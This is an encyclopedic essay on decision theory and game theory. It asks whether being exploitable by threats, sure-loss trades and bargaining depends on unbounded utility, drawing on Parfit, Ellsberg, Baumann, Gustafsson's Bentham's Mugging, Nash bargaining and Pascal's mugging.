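# Whether exploitability in conflict depends on unbounded expected-value maximisation

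## What exploitation, threats and expected-value maximisation are

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is exploitable when another party can get it to act in a way that benefits that party at the agent's expense. The agent may be a person, firm, state or computer program, and the exploiter may use threats, early commitments or a series of trades that each look acceptable. Some theorists attribute exploitability to maximising expected value with no upper limit on the stakes. Others attribute it to a readiness to adjust to whatever incentives another party has set up, which can be found in systems that follow crude rules of thumb as well as in ideal reasoners.

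*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes a case, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber tells a man that he will start to kill the man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the robber would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, since the robber may kill the whole family to make his own capture less likely. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. The robber now sees that threats are pointless, and he has less reason to kill anyone because a man in that state cannot call the police. The drugged man still wants things, and in Parfit's telling he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but the incentives the robber sets up no longer influence what he does. Parfit gives no hint whether the man's utility has an upper limit, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

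### Exploitation and threats

Exploitation requires a gain for the exploiter. If a robber carries out his threat and leaves with nothing, he has terribly harmed his victim but has not exploited him. A policy of never giving in can therefore make an agent impossible to exploit by threats and still leave it badly hurt.

"Threat" also needs a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers a speaker who says he will do X unless the listener does Y. The statement is a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. If a man will not open his safe, killing his children would take the robber time, provoke a harsher pursuit and gain him no money, so the robber's demand rests on a threat. Killing witnesses after the safe is open may well serve the robber's interests, and the man could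 not remove that motive by changing how he responds to threats.

Under this definition, a threat need not involve violence. One of Parfit's examples is a partner in a joint venture who refuses to co-operate unless he gets the largest share, when no one would benefit further without him. Parfit also allows for defensive threats, which are meant to deter an aggressor rather than exploit anyone. In a more extreme example, one of two people on a desert island forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The only limit on his power is that the victim's life must stay worth living, because otherwise giving in would be no better for the victim than the explosion.

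Carrying out a threat is by definition worse for the person who made it, so the victim needs some reason to believe it will be carried out. Parfit assumes that his islanders are transparent, meaning unable to deceive each other, and that the one with the bomb has made himself a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always does what he has threatened even when he knows it will be worse for him. A commitment, meaning a binding and visible restriction on one's own later choices, can also make a threat believable, without any change of character.

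### Expected value and sure-loss trades

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. An option L that leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ then has the expected utility

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the agent picks the option for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives as an example a lottery with an even chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. For an agent whose utility simply equals dollars, the lottery is worth 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so it would give up a certain $170 for the lottery and would not give up a certain $190.

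Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the agent's preferences, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. No utility is therefore large in itself. But rescaling doesn't change whether a utility function has limits. A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers, and unbounded if there is no limit on how good, or no limit on how bad, an outcome can be.

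A utility function can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite value. An agent that values only the number of paper clips in the universe has an unbounded utility function, although every possible number of paper clips is finite. Such a function can assign infinite expected value to a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, a fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and if that happens on the nth toss, the player receives 2ⁿ units. If these are units of utility, the first toss contributes ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected value, the second contributes ¼ × 4 = 1, and so on. The sum is infinite, so an expected-value maximiser would give up any finite amount of utility to play. If the agent's utility has a ceiling of 1,024 units, the first ten tosses contribute 10 and all later tosses together contribute 1, so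 the game's expected value is 11.

Some forms of exploitation need no threat. A sure-loss trade is a series of bets or exchanges, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off whatever happens. Philosophers call it a Dutch book when it consists of bets and a money pump when it consists of exchanges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which an agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and also believes its negation to degree 0.51. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who knows how the agent bets can sell it both, collecting $1.02 and paying out $1 whether or not the statement is true.

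The victim in this example has tiny stakes and is not an ideal maximiser. The theory requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one, and the victim loses because its probabilities do not. Philosophers have mostly used such sure-loss trades to argue for being a maximiser. In 1999, however, Vann McGee constructed an infinite series of bets that an expected-value maximiser with unbounded utility would accept and lose on.

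### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Much of the disagreement about exploitability comes from using the word "bounded" in three senses. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay defending bounded utility, uses one sense when it recommends limits on how good or bad an outcome can be. *The Unified Theory of Normative Ethics*, another essay, uses another when it calls agents "bounded" because they lack the resources to reason through every decision. An agent can have either of these limits without the other.

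Unbounded utility is a property of what the agent values. Arguments about threats of enormous harm with a tiny probability depend on it. The main example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $5 and threatens some astronomically large harm if refused. McGee's series of bets also depends on unbounded utility.

"Unbounded" can also describe an agent that recognises no limit on its means. Such an agent will lie, threaten, break a promise or hand over anything it owns whenever it expects doing so to have better consequences, even if its goal is modest and has a fixed maximum. The dispute over whether constraints and dispositions protect an agent concerns this meaning. Parfit's "threat-ignorer", who refuses every threat even when he knows that refusing will be worse for him, has ruled out one means of getting what he wants without changing what he wants.

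The remaining meaning concerns computing power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses its title term for people with limits on what they can perceive, remember and process, which includes everyone with a body. The opposite is an idealised reasoner that calculates every consequence exactly. Three questions depend on how much an agent can compute: who commits first, whether more thinking makes an agent easier to exploit, and whether simple learning rules have the same weaknesses as deliberate calculation.

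An agent can have any combination of these properties. A short program that counts paper clips and chooses the action with the higher count has unbounded utility but almost no computing power. An ideal reasoner may have utilities bounded between 0 and 1. Evidence that one of them falls for a trick is not by itself evidence about the other. The phrase "unbounded maximiser" is ambiguous because it could describe either one.

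### Bullies and cowards

The AI-safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the most direct case that the weakness lies somewhere other than in unbounded utility, in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI-safety work. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" for agents that choose "entirely on the basis of the expected consequences" of their actions. Such agents do not care about historical facts, including whether their present options result from somebody's past malicious behaviour. "Forward-looking agents" is a clearer name, because "consequentialism" also refers to a family of moral theories. The idea is standard. *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, a game-theory paper, describes the same assumption in decision theory, that a person judges an act only by the consequences it may bring about.

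The definition requires neither unbounded utility nor exact calculation. An agent whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1 can satisfy it, and so can one that guesses at consequences and is often wrong. But the definition includes the word "expected", so the agent must in some way anticipate the consequences of its actions. An agent that acts purely from habit doesn't strictly meet the definition, even if it happens to behave the same way, and extending Kokotajlo's claims to such agents requires a further argument. Kokotajlo calls the definition "somewhat fuzzy".

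An expected-value maximiser need not be forward-looking in Kokotajlo's sense. Decision theorists usually let an outcome include any fact that matters to the agent, including the fact that a bully created the present choice. An agent that assigns a low utility to rewarding bullies therefore still maximises expected utility, but it isn't forward-looking in this sense. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will, over time, either be inconsistent or fail to be forward-looking. Limited agents are often inconsistent, so the theorem still allows for many agents that look only forward and maximise badly.

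Kokotajlo concludes from this definition that consequentialists are "bullies", because they will threaten someone to the extent that they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate. He also calls them "cowards", because they adapt to incentives that others have set, regardless of how those incentives came about. Both traits follow from indifference to the past. Only cowardice makes an agent exploitable, but because these agents are also bullies, a population of them contains exploiters as well as victims, and each agent has a motive to commit before the others do.

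Reputation qualifies this claim. A child who considers only future consequences will still refuse to give a bully their lunch money if they think paying would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo expects this protection to fail when the stakes of the present demand are high enough or the effects on reputation are weak enough. He adds that repeated dealings don't guarantee protection either, citing the folk theorem, a result in game theory that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones.

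Making a threat takes very little sophistication. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She had no way to bind herself to carrying out the threat, and Kokotajlo invites the reader to imagine how badly things would have gone if she had. He argues informally from a definition and a few examples, without a model or experiment. He describes his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later added a note that they had stood the test of time.

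### Two answers and how to test them

On one view, unbounded maximisation itself makes an agent exploitable. If an agent cares without limit about some quantity, a larger threat always carries more weight, so a stranger who wants its money can make up for the implausibility of a threat by naming a greater harm. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* concludes that an agent that gives in to Pascal's mugging is open to anyone who wants free money, while an agent with bounded utility can't be exploited in this way. McGee's proof gives this view formal support, although the essay grants that nobody has time for an infinite series of bets. People drawn to this view often propose a homeostatic agent as the safer design. Such an agent has several drives, each of which switches on when something runs short and switches off once the shortage is over.

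The rival view is that any agent is exploitable if its behaviour responds to incentives set by others. A threat makes one option worse than another, and it works if the victim notices the difference and acts on it. The man at the safe can be threatened without having any opinion about astronomically large harms. Limited agents look vulnerable on this view too. *The Unified Theory of Normative Ethics* argues that, because full reasoning about consequences is too slow and demanding for every decision, such agents build up rules of thumb based on what each kind of action tends to lead to. Handing over one's wallet at gunpoint is a good rule of this kind. But the same process may also produce the rule "never pay a blackmailer", which would protect the agent, so an agent that approximates a maximiser does not necessarily share this weakness.

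The two views imply different remedies. If unbounded maximisation is to blame, capping utility or pursuing it less thoroughly should remove the weakness. If responsiveness to other people's incentives is to blame, those changes should leave most of the weakness in place, but a firm policy of not responding to threats should protect even an agent with unbounded utility. Both views could be right about different mechanisms, so each way of exploiting an agent needs to be examined separately, using three questions.

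One can test whether exploitation depends on unbounded utility by replacing the victim's utility function with one that gives the same values for every outcome possible in the conflict and is constant beyond them. If the victim still gives in, the lack of an upper limit was not the cause.

Some exploits work even if the victim does not maximise expected value exactly, for example because it misjudges probabilities or settles for an option that is good enough. Others work only if the victim follows an expected-value calculation exactly.

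Answering the question about exactness does not settle whether a limited system that only approximates maximisation shares the weakness. A mechanism of exploitation may tolerate plenty of error and still fail against a real limited agent because the agent does not understand the threat, habitually refuses, or cannot follow a long series of trades. Limits can also expose an agent to tricks that would never work on an ideal reasoner, as they did for the bettor who paid $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar.

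## Ordinary threats against an agent that looks only at consequences

The victim of an ordinary threat must choose between a small certain loss and the risk of a larger one. The stakes can be a few dollars and the probability one in five, so such threats are a good first test of whether an agent must have unbounded utility to be exploitable.

### The condition for giving in

Suppose that meeting the demand would cost the victim d, that the threatened harm would cost it H, and that the threatener will act with probability q if the victim refuses. Both costs are in units of the victim's own utility. Giving in costs d for certain. Refusing costs H with probability q and nothing otherwise, which is an expected cost of qH. An agent that looks only at expected consequences therefore gives in when qH > d, or

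q > d/H.

The ratio d/H is the critical probability. It falls when the threatener asks for less or threatens something worse.

This assumes that the threatener won't do the harm once he gets what he wants. If he would still do it with probability r, the expected loss from giving in is d + rH, and the condition for giving in becomes q − r > d/H. For example, a victim who expects a robber to shoot the witnesses anyway has little reason to open the safe.

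The idea goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a series of public lectures in Boston on the art of coercion in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed version of the first lecture, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" for the probability of punishment above which the victim does better to comply. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* gives an example in which the victim loses 0 if a refusal succeeds, 20 by complying and 100 if a refusal is punished. The critical risk is then 20/100, or 20%. The 0 and the 100 only fix the scale, so victims differ only in where the loss from complying falls between them.

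Ellsberg (1970) later used the idea to explain why a much stronger threatener can fail. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* compares the American threats that got Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962 with the bombing that failed to stop North Vietnam's support for the insurgency in the South. The Soviet leaders could comply without putting their regime at risk, so their d was modest. North Vietnam's leaders were being asked for something they valued far more, so their critical probability was high. They also had less reason to believe that the United States would carry out its ultimate threats, so their estimate of q was low. Ellsberg had taken part in both episodes and studied them afterwards, but he put no numbers on either quantity, so the comparison illustrates the condition without testing it.

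### A threat that costs $500 to carry out

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Tobias Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and utility linear in money. Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Here d is 1,000 and H is 10,000, so Bob's critical probability is 10%. If he pays, he keeps $9,000. If he refuses and there is a 5% chance that Alice presses the button, he keeps $9,500 on average, so he should refuse. If the chance is 20%, he keeps only $8,000 on average, so he should pay.

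If all of Bob's utilities are divided by 10,000, his three possible outcomes are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. Giving in then lowers his utility by 0.1 and the threatened harm lowers it by 1, so the critical probability is still 10%. If we also assume that Bob's utility stays between 0 and 1 in every situation, including those Alice could never bring about, then his utility is bounded and he makes the same choice as before.

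A bound does matter if it changes the utilities of outcomes within the conflict, but it can make an agent either easier or harder to threaten. Suppose that Bob's utility for owning w dollars is 1 − e^(−w/5,000), which rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. Losing $1,000 of his $10,000 lowers his utility by about 0.030, and losing everything lowers it by about 0.865, so his critical probability drops to about 3.5%. The ceiling makes Bob easier to threaten because his tenth thousand dollars matters much less to him than his first. A floor has the opposite effect. If Bob's utility is linear down to $5,000 and constant below that, losing everything is no worse for him than losing half, and his critical probability rises to 20%.

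Bob doesn't have to calculate well to be exploitable. If the true chance that Alice presses the button is 50%, he can underestimate it by a factor of four and still pay. A rule of thumb such as "pay if the demand is small and the threat looks serious" would lead to the same choice without any arithmetic.

A bank teller in one of Ellsberg's examples seems to have done something of this kind. In December 1958 an elderly woman carrying a glass of colourless liquid handed the teller at a New York bank a note threatening to throw acid in his face. He gave her $3,420. As Tim Harford pointed out in *The art of blackmail* (2013), throwing the acid would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, and when police caught her at a second robbery, her glass held tap water. But the money wasn't the teller's own, so he lost almost nothing by complying, and even a small chance of injury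 was reason enough to do so. Banks later introduced locks and alarms that staff could not override, so tellers could no longer choose whether to comply.

### Why the threatener must also be willing to lose

If Bob refuses, Alice can either keep her $10,000 or press the button and be left with $9,500. If she also looks only at consequences from that moment on, she will not press it. Bob can work this out, so he sets q at zero and refuses. Exploitation therefore does not occur between two exact maximisers who understand each other's position and cannot commit themselves.

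Another of Baumann's posts, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, applies the same reasoning to agents that consider only the causal effects of each choice. This trait means they would give in to a sufficiently credible threat, but it may also leave them unable to commit to carrying out threats of their own, so others could ignore those threats.

Maximisation has to be combined with something that makes q greater than zero, such as a commitment or a doubt about the threatener's rationality. The doubt can be small. If Bob believes that one in nine of the people who make this threat would press the button, and can't tell whether Alice is one of them, he should pay her. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gives critical risk a firmer basis in a similar way, by modelling a nuclear crisis as a series of moves between states with incomplete information.

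Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses. The threat is still a gamble, because Bob may refuse anyway. She gains $1,000 if he gives in, which has probability p, and loses $500 if he refuses. The threat pays on average when 1,000p > 500(1 − p), or when p is above one third.

Baumann proposes three ratios for judging when extortion is feasible, and suggests that extortion works well only if all three favour the threatener.

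| Ratio | Meaning | In the example | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Threatener's gain if the victim pays, divided by the cost of carrying out the threat | 1,000/500 = 2 | r₁ > 1 |
| r₂ | Victim's loss from paying, divided by the further loss if the threatener acts instead | 1,000/9,000 = 1/9 | r₂ < 1 |
| t | Harm to the victim, divided by the cost to the threatener | 10,000/500 = 20 | t > 1 |

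The first two of Baumann's heuristics follow from the calculations above. Alice needs Bob to give in with a probability above 1/(1 + r₁), so if r₁ > 1, she can profit even if Bob is somewhat more likely to refuse than to pay. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, r₁ would be 0.2, and she would need Bob to give in more than five times out of six. Bob's critical probability is r₂/(1 + r₂), so if r₂ < 1, he may pay even if he thinks the threat is more likely empty than real. If Alice demanded $9,000, r₂ would be 9 and his critical probability would be 90%.

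The condition on t is less well justified, because it compares Alice's utility with Bob's. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 would raise t from 20 to 2,000 without changing anyone's preferences. Dollars provide a common scale in the example, but there the condition is redundant. If the payment is worth more to Alice than pressing the button would cost her, and Bob would lose more from the button than from paying, then the button must harm Bob more than it costs Alice.

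A threatener can often choose the size of the threat. *Credible commitments*, a set of lecture notes, explains that a promise burdens its maker when it works, whereas a threat does so when it fails. A successful threat is never carried out, so there is no apparent limit on how damaging the threatened act can be. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023), summarising Schelling, adds that threats sometimes fail or are carried out by accident, which gives the threatener a reason to use the smallest threat that will work. If only a large threat is available, the threatener can reduce it by leaving to chance whether it is carried out.

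Alice could, for example, connect her button to a device that presses it with 15% probability if Bob refuses. Refusing would then cost Bob $1,500 on average, which is still more than the $1,000 she demands. But his refusal would cost Alice only $75 on average, so she would profit as long as Bob gave in more than about 7% of the time. Extortion can therefore become cheaper for the threatener without increasing the harm.

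Giving in can also invite further extortion. If paying Alice would lead two other people to extract $1,000 each, giving in would cost Bob $3,000, and his critical probability would rise to 30%. Bob could also threaten to retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he has a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in response, Alice risks losing $2,500, and her threat pays only if he gives in more than 71% of the time. However, pressing the button would cost Bob money and recover nothing, so if he is forward-looking and can't commit himself, he has the same difficulty with his counterthreat as Alice has with her threat.

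### Bentham's Mugging

Bob cares only about his own money, but an agent that cares about everyone is vulnerable to more kinds of threat, because people can threaten to hurt anybody, including themselves. *Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022) explores this weakness in a three-part dialogue between a mugger and a character named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

In the first part, Bentham is an act utilitarian, who believes he ought to do whatever produces more utility than any alternative. The mugger asks for ten pounds, and Bentham declines because he would put the money to better use himself. The mugger then says he will cut off his own finger unless he gets the money. He is a deontologist, who believes in duties that hold whatever the results, and he keeps his word. Bentham thinks the mugger should just keep his finger. The mugger answers that an act utilitarian should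 care about what the mugger would do, whether or not he should do it, and that his finger is clearly worth more than ten pounds. Bentham worries about encouraging copycats, but he pays after the mugger promises secrecy and raises the stakes to two fingers.

The mugger's plan counts as a threat because cutting off his own fingers would be bad for him and would also set back Bentham's goal of increasing everyone's utility. The threat doesn't require unbounded utility. Gustafsson stipulates that the mugger would certainly carry it out, but certainty isn't necessary. If two fingers matter a thousand times as much to Bentham as ten pounds, he should pay whenever the chance that the mugger would do it is above one in a thousand.

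By the second part Bentham has become a rule utilitarian, who follows whatever rule prescribes the best possible combination of everybody's acts. In the best combination he keeps his money and the mugger keeps his fingers, so the old scheme no longer works. The mugger instead asks for ten pounds for a course that would make him an effective altruist. The best combination is now for Bentham to pay and the mugger to take the course, so Bentham's theory requires him to pay, even though the mugger would keep the money and skip the course. An act utilitarian who knew this would have refused.

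Bentham's next theory selects the code of rules that would be best if the overwhelming majority of people internalised it. The mugger announces that if most people internalised a code, he would too. Bentham must therefore assume that the mugger would comply when working out which code is best, and that code plausibly requires Bentham to pay for the course. But most people have not actually internalised the code, so the mugger would still keep the money.

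Bentham then returns to act utilitarianism, with the exception that saving people from harm no longer counts if they can save themselves. The mugger can avoid losing a finger by not cutting it off, so Bentham can ignore the threat. Before going off on an errand, the mugger asks whether the exception also covers harms that people could have avoided in the past. Bentham says it doesn't, because he would save someone drowning in a pond even if that person had gone in freely.

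In the third part, the mugger comes back after making a binding arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the mugger's finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger can no longer prevent the harm, so Bentham has to count it again. This exploits the same indifference to the past that Kokotajlo uses to define forward-looking agents. Bentham could block this threat by also ignoring harms that people could have avoided earlier, but then he would have to leave some drowning people in the pond.

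Bentham's last theory tells him to maximise utility only in ways that don't leave him open to blatant muggings, threats or blackmail. This finally stops the mugger, who complains that the restriction is ad hoc and doesn't explain why paying would be wrong. Bentham also can't define a mugging and says only that he knows one when he sees one. A charity that warns of deaths unless people donate isn't mugging anyone, but a hunger striker who demands money might be, and Bentham has no rule for telling the two apart. If he misjudges a case, he will either pay a mugger or abandon people in real need.

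The dialogue also shows that agents can be exploited even if they are not forward-looking. Rule utilitarianism requires Bentham to pay for the course because its verdict depends on what the mugger could do rather than what he will do, and Bentham keeps his money only by giving up the theory. But the mugger is an unusually capable opponent, because he knows exactly which theory Bentham holds and can design a new scheme for each one. That would be much harder against a real person with inconsistent moral habits.

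### Whether a bound helps in bargaining

Alice's demand was fixed, but threateners and victims often haggle. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because both sides do better with a deal than if the threatener carries out the threat. Bargaining theory can therefore help show whether bounded utility protects a victim.

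The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution in 1950. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' utility gains, each measured from what that player gets if they fail to agree. Suppose that two players are dividing 100 and get nothing without an agreement. If both have utility equal to the amount they receive, they get 50 each. Now suppose that the second player's utility is the square root of the amount. If the first player gets x, Nash's solution maximises

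x · √(100 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2(100 − x), so x is 66.7 and the second player gets only 33.3.

The second player does worse because its utility function is curved, which economists call risk aversion. It would value an even chance of getting 100 no more than a certain 25, while the first player would value it at 50. Neither utility function has an upper limit, but adding one would not change the result. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) lists the axioms behind Nash's solution, one of which requires that rescaling either player's utilities leave the agreement unchanged. Rescaling both functions to fit between 0 and 1 therefore has no effect. Making them constant above 100 has no effect either, since neither player can receive more than that.

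A bounded utility function can have the same disadvantage, because it has to flatten out somewhere. If the second player's utility for an amount y is 1 − e^(−y/50), which has a ceiling of 1, it gets about 39.6. A ceiling that no likely agreement reaches makes no difference to Nash's solution. A player who values every unit equally up to 80, and nothing beyond, still gets 50 against a linear opponent. If its ceiling is at 40, it gets 40 and wants nothing more, so the lower ceiling makes it easier to satisfy without making it a tougher negotiator.

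Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it as the claim that a player gets more against a more risk-averse opponent. The result requires that both players maximise expected utility and that failing to agree is the worst outcome for both. The more risk-averse opponent must be more averse to every possible gamble, which means that its utility function is an increasing and strictly concave function of the less risk-averse opponent's. The result holds for Nash's solution and for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the highest utility it could have got. Under the latter, the linear player in the square-root example gets 61.8.

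Rausser and Simon show that the result fails if the opponent is more cautious about nearly every gamble but not about those that could end in no agreement or a deal almost as bad. Such an opponent can be the tougher bargainer against everyone. Under Nash's solution, fear of bad outcomes weakens a player, but its attitude to gambles among good outcomes does not.

Risk aversion can even be an advantage. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) consider agreements that are gambles and might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept one. The standard result, that risk aversion weakens a player's bargaining position, also depends on expected-utility maximisation. Volij and Winter instead use a theory in which people value money linearly but give probabilities uneven weight.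 If both players are risk-averse in this sense, becoming more so doesn't change the Nash split. A limited agent that approximates expected-value maximisation in most situations might therefore avoid this weakness if it handles risk by a different rule.

Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button unless she and Bob agree on a payment m. Without a deal, she would have $9,500 and he would have nothing. If both have linear utility, Nash's solution maximises (500 + m)(10,000 − m), and Bob pays $4,750. If Bob's utility is the square root of his money, he pays $6,500. Capping his utility at its value for $10,000 would not reduce either payment.

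### What executed threats cost different moral views

A threat can do great damage even if nobody profits from it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a distant future in which groups with different moral views bargain over enormous resources. One group could try to extort resources from another that cares about animals by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Whether or not the second group gives in, it will probably think the world is worse than if the first group had never existed.

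Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future would be, on different moral views, if groups spent a small but meaningful share of all resources on carrying out threats. A "mostly-great" future achieves most of the value it could. Some views combine goods and bads jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods before applying any limit. Others treat them separately, with one limit for goods and another, if any, for bads.

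| Limit on how good the future can be | How goods and bads combine | Weight of bads | Is a mostly-great future likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Jointly | Not very heavy | Likely |
| Bounded | Jointly | Heavy | Unlikely |
| Bounded | Separately | Lower limit at least as large as the upper one | Unlikely, with a total value of zero at most |
| Bounded | Separately | No lower limit, or one much larger than the upper limit | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
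| Unbounded | Either way | Not heavy | Uncertain |
| Unbounded | Either way | Heavy | Unlikely |

An upper bound therefore helps only in some cases. If a view combines goods and bads and doesn't give bads much extra weight, a rich civilisation can produce enough good to outweigh the threats. If a view treats them separately, further goods add almost nothing near their limit, but the bads keep accumulating. With limits of 1 for goods and −1 for bads, a large enough civilisation would reach both, for a total of zero. With no lower limit, the total could keep falling, so the view that loses most can be one that is bounded above and unbounded below.

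Moorhouse and MacAskill are uncertain whether trade and compromise would produce a mostly-great future on views without an upper bound, even when bads carry no extra weight. People who hold such views may want every available resource, which leaves little room for compromise with each other. If groups could prevent threats altogether, these would be the only views in the table for which trade and compromise failed to produce a mostly-great future. The comparison is informal, and they acknowledge that they have not studied threats in depth. They also point out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carried out a threat.

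## Threats of enormous harm with a tiny probability

Alice could destroy no more than Bob's $10,000, so he had no reason to pay her $1,000 unless he thought she was at least 10% likely to press the button. A threatener who can name any harm doesn't have this problem, because for a fixed demand d, the critical probability d/H shrinks towards zero as the harm H grows. A demand for 5 units needs a probability above 10% if the threatened harm is 50, but only above one in a trillion if the harm is 5 trillion. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for the victim, then for any probability above zero, some harm is large enough to make giving in the better choice.

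### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who claims that our world is a simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. The stranger threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, an enormous but finite number, unless he gets five dollars. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet.

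The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. It has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe, so nobody could write it out in full. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger, but anyone can name it in six characters.

Solomonoff induction, a standard way to formalise Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations), gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The mugger's story is complicated, so K is large. If K were a million, the probability would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. But multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction barely changes it. Raising the claimed death toll from a thousand to 3↑↑↑↑3 makes the program only slightly longer.

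The mugger therefore gains a great deal from being able to choose the number. Most thousand-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits, which take about 3,300 bits. Naming one of them would lower the probability of the story by roughly as much as it raised the stakes. The mugger can instead pick a number such as 3↑↑↑↑3, which is far larger but has a short description.

The mugger also needs much less than Alice did. He has made no commitment and probably has no powers, but the victim is uncertain and so gives his threat a probability above zero. If he has no powers, he loses nothing when the victim refuses. Even if the victim's estimate of the probability is too low by a factor of a trillion, a mugger who has named a large enough number still gets his money.

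One objection is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. If r is the chance that the mugger kills the people even if the victim pays, then the difference q − r has to exceed d/H. In the comments, one of Yudkowsky's readers argued that q is larger than r because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that someone who opens with an outrageous claim in order to make money can't be trusted to do so. The victim should keep the five dollars if q and r are exactly equal, but if they differ at all, a large enough number of threatened deaths makes the difference outweigh everything else the victim cares about, even though nobody could estimate that difference reliably.

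Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that followed such a rule exactly. A person would probably dismiss the threat and assume that the stranger just wanted five dollars. A program that multiplied the probability by the harm would not dismiss it unless its designers had given it some reason to.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Nick Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a larger payment the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, or 20,000 livres. Pascal answers that he finds a repayment of that size much less likely than one of 100 livres.

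The mugger then says that he can use magic to produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's utility is unbounded and proportional to the number of happy days. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the exchange fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth an expected 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

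*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post from 2010, points out that a policy of refusing all threats would defeat Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's. Bostrom's mugger offers a reward. An agent can refuse all threats and still benefit from ordinary trade, but not if it also refuses all offers, so it needs some way to tell that the mugger's offer is worthless.

### Whether belief should fall as the number rises

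Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests a solution. In *Counting on numbers*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom that the more the mugger promises, the less credible Pascal should find him.

Whether the victim pays depends on how fast the probability of the threatened harm falls as its size grows. Suppose the mugger demands 5 units and the victim assigns a probability of 1/√H to a harm of size H. The expected harm is then H × 1/√H = √H, which exceeds 5 once H is above 25, so the victim pays. If the probability is instead 1/H, the expected harm is always 1, and the victim refuses however large the threat. To refuse every such threat, the victim needs a probability that falls at least in proportion to the size of the harm and never levels off.

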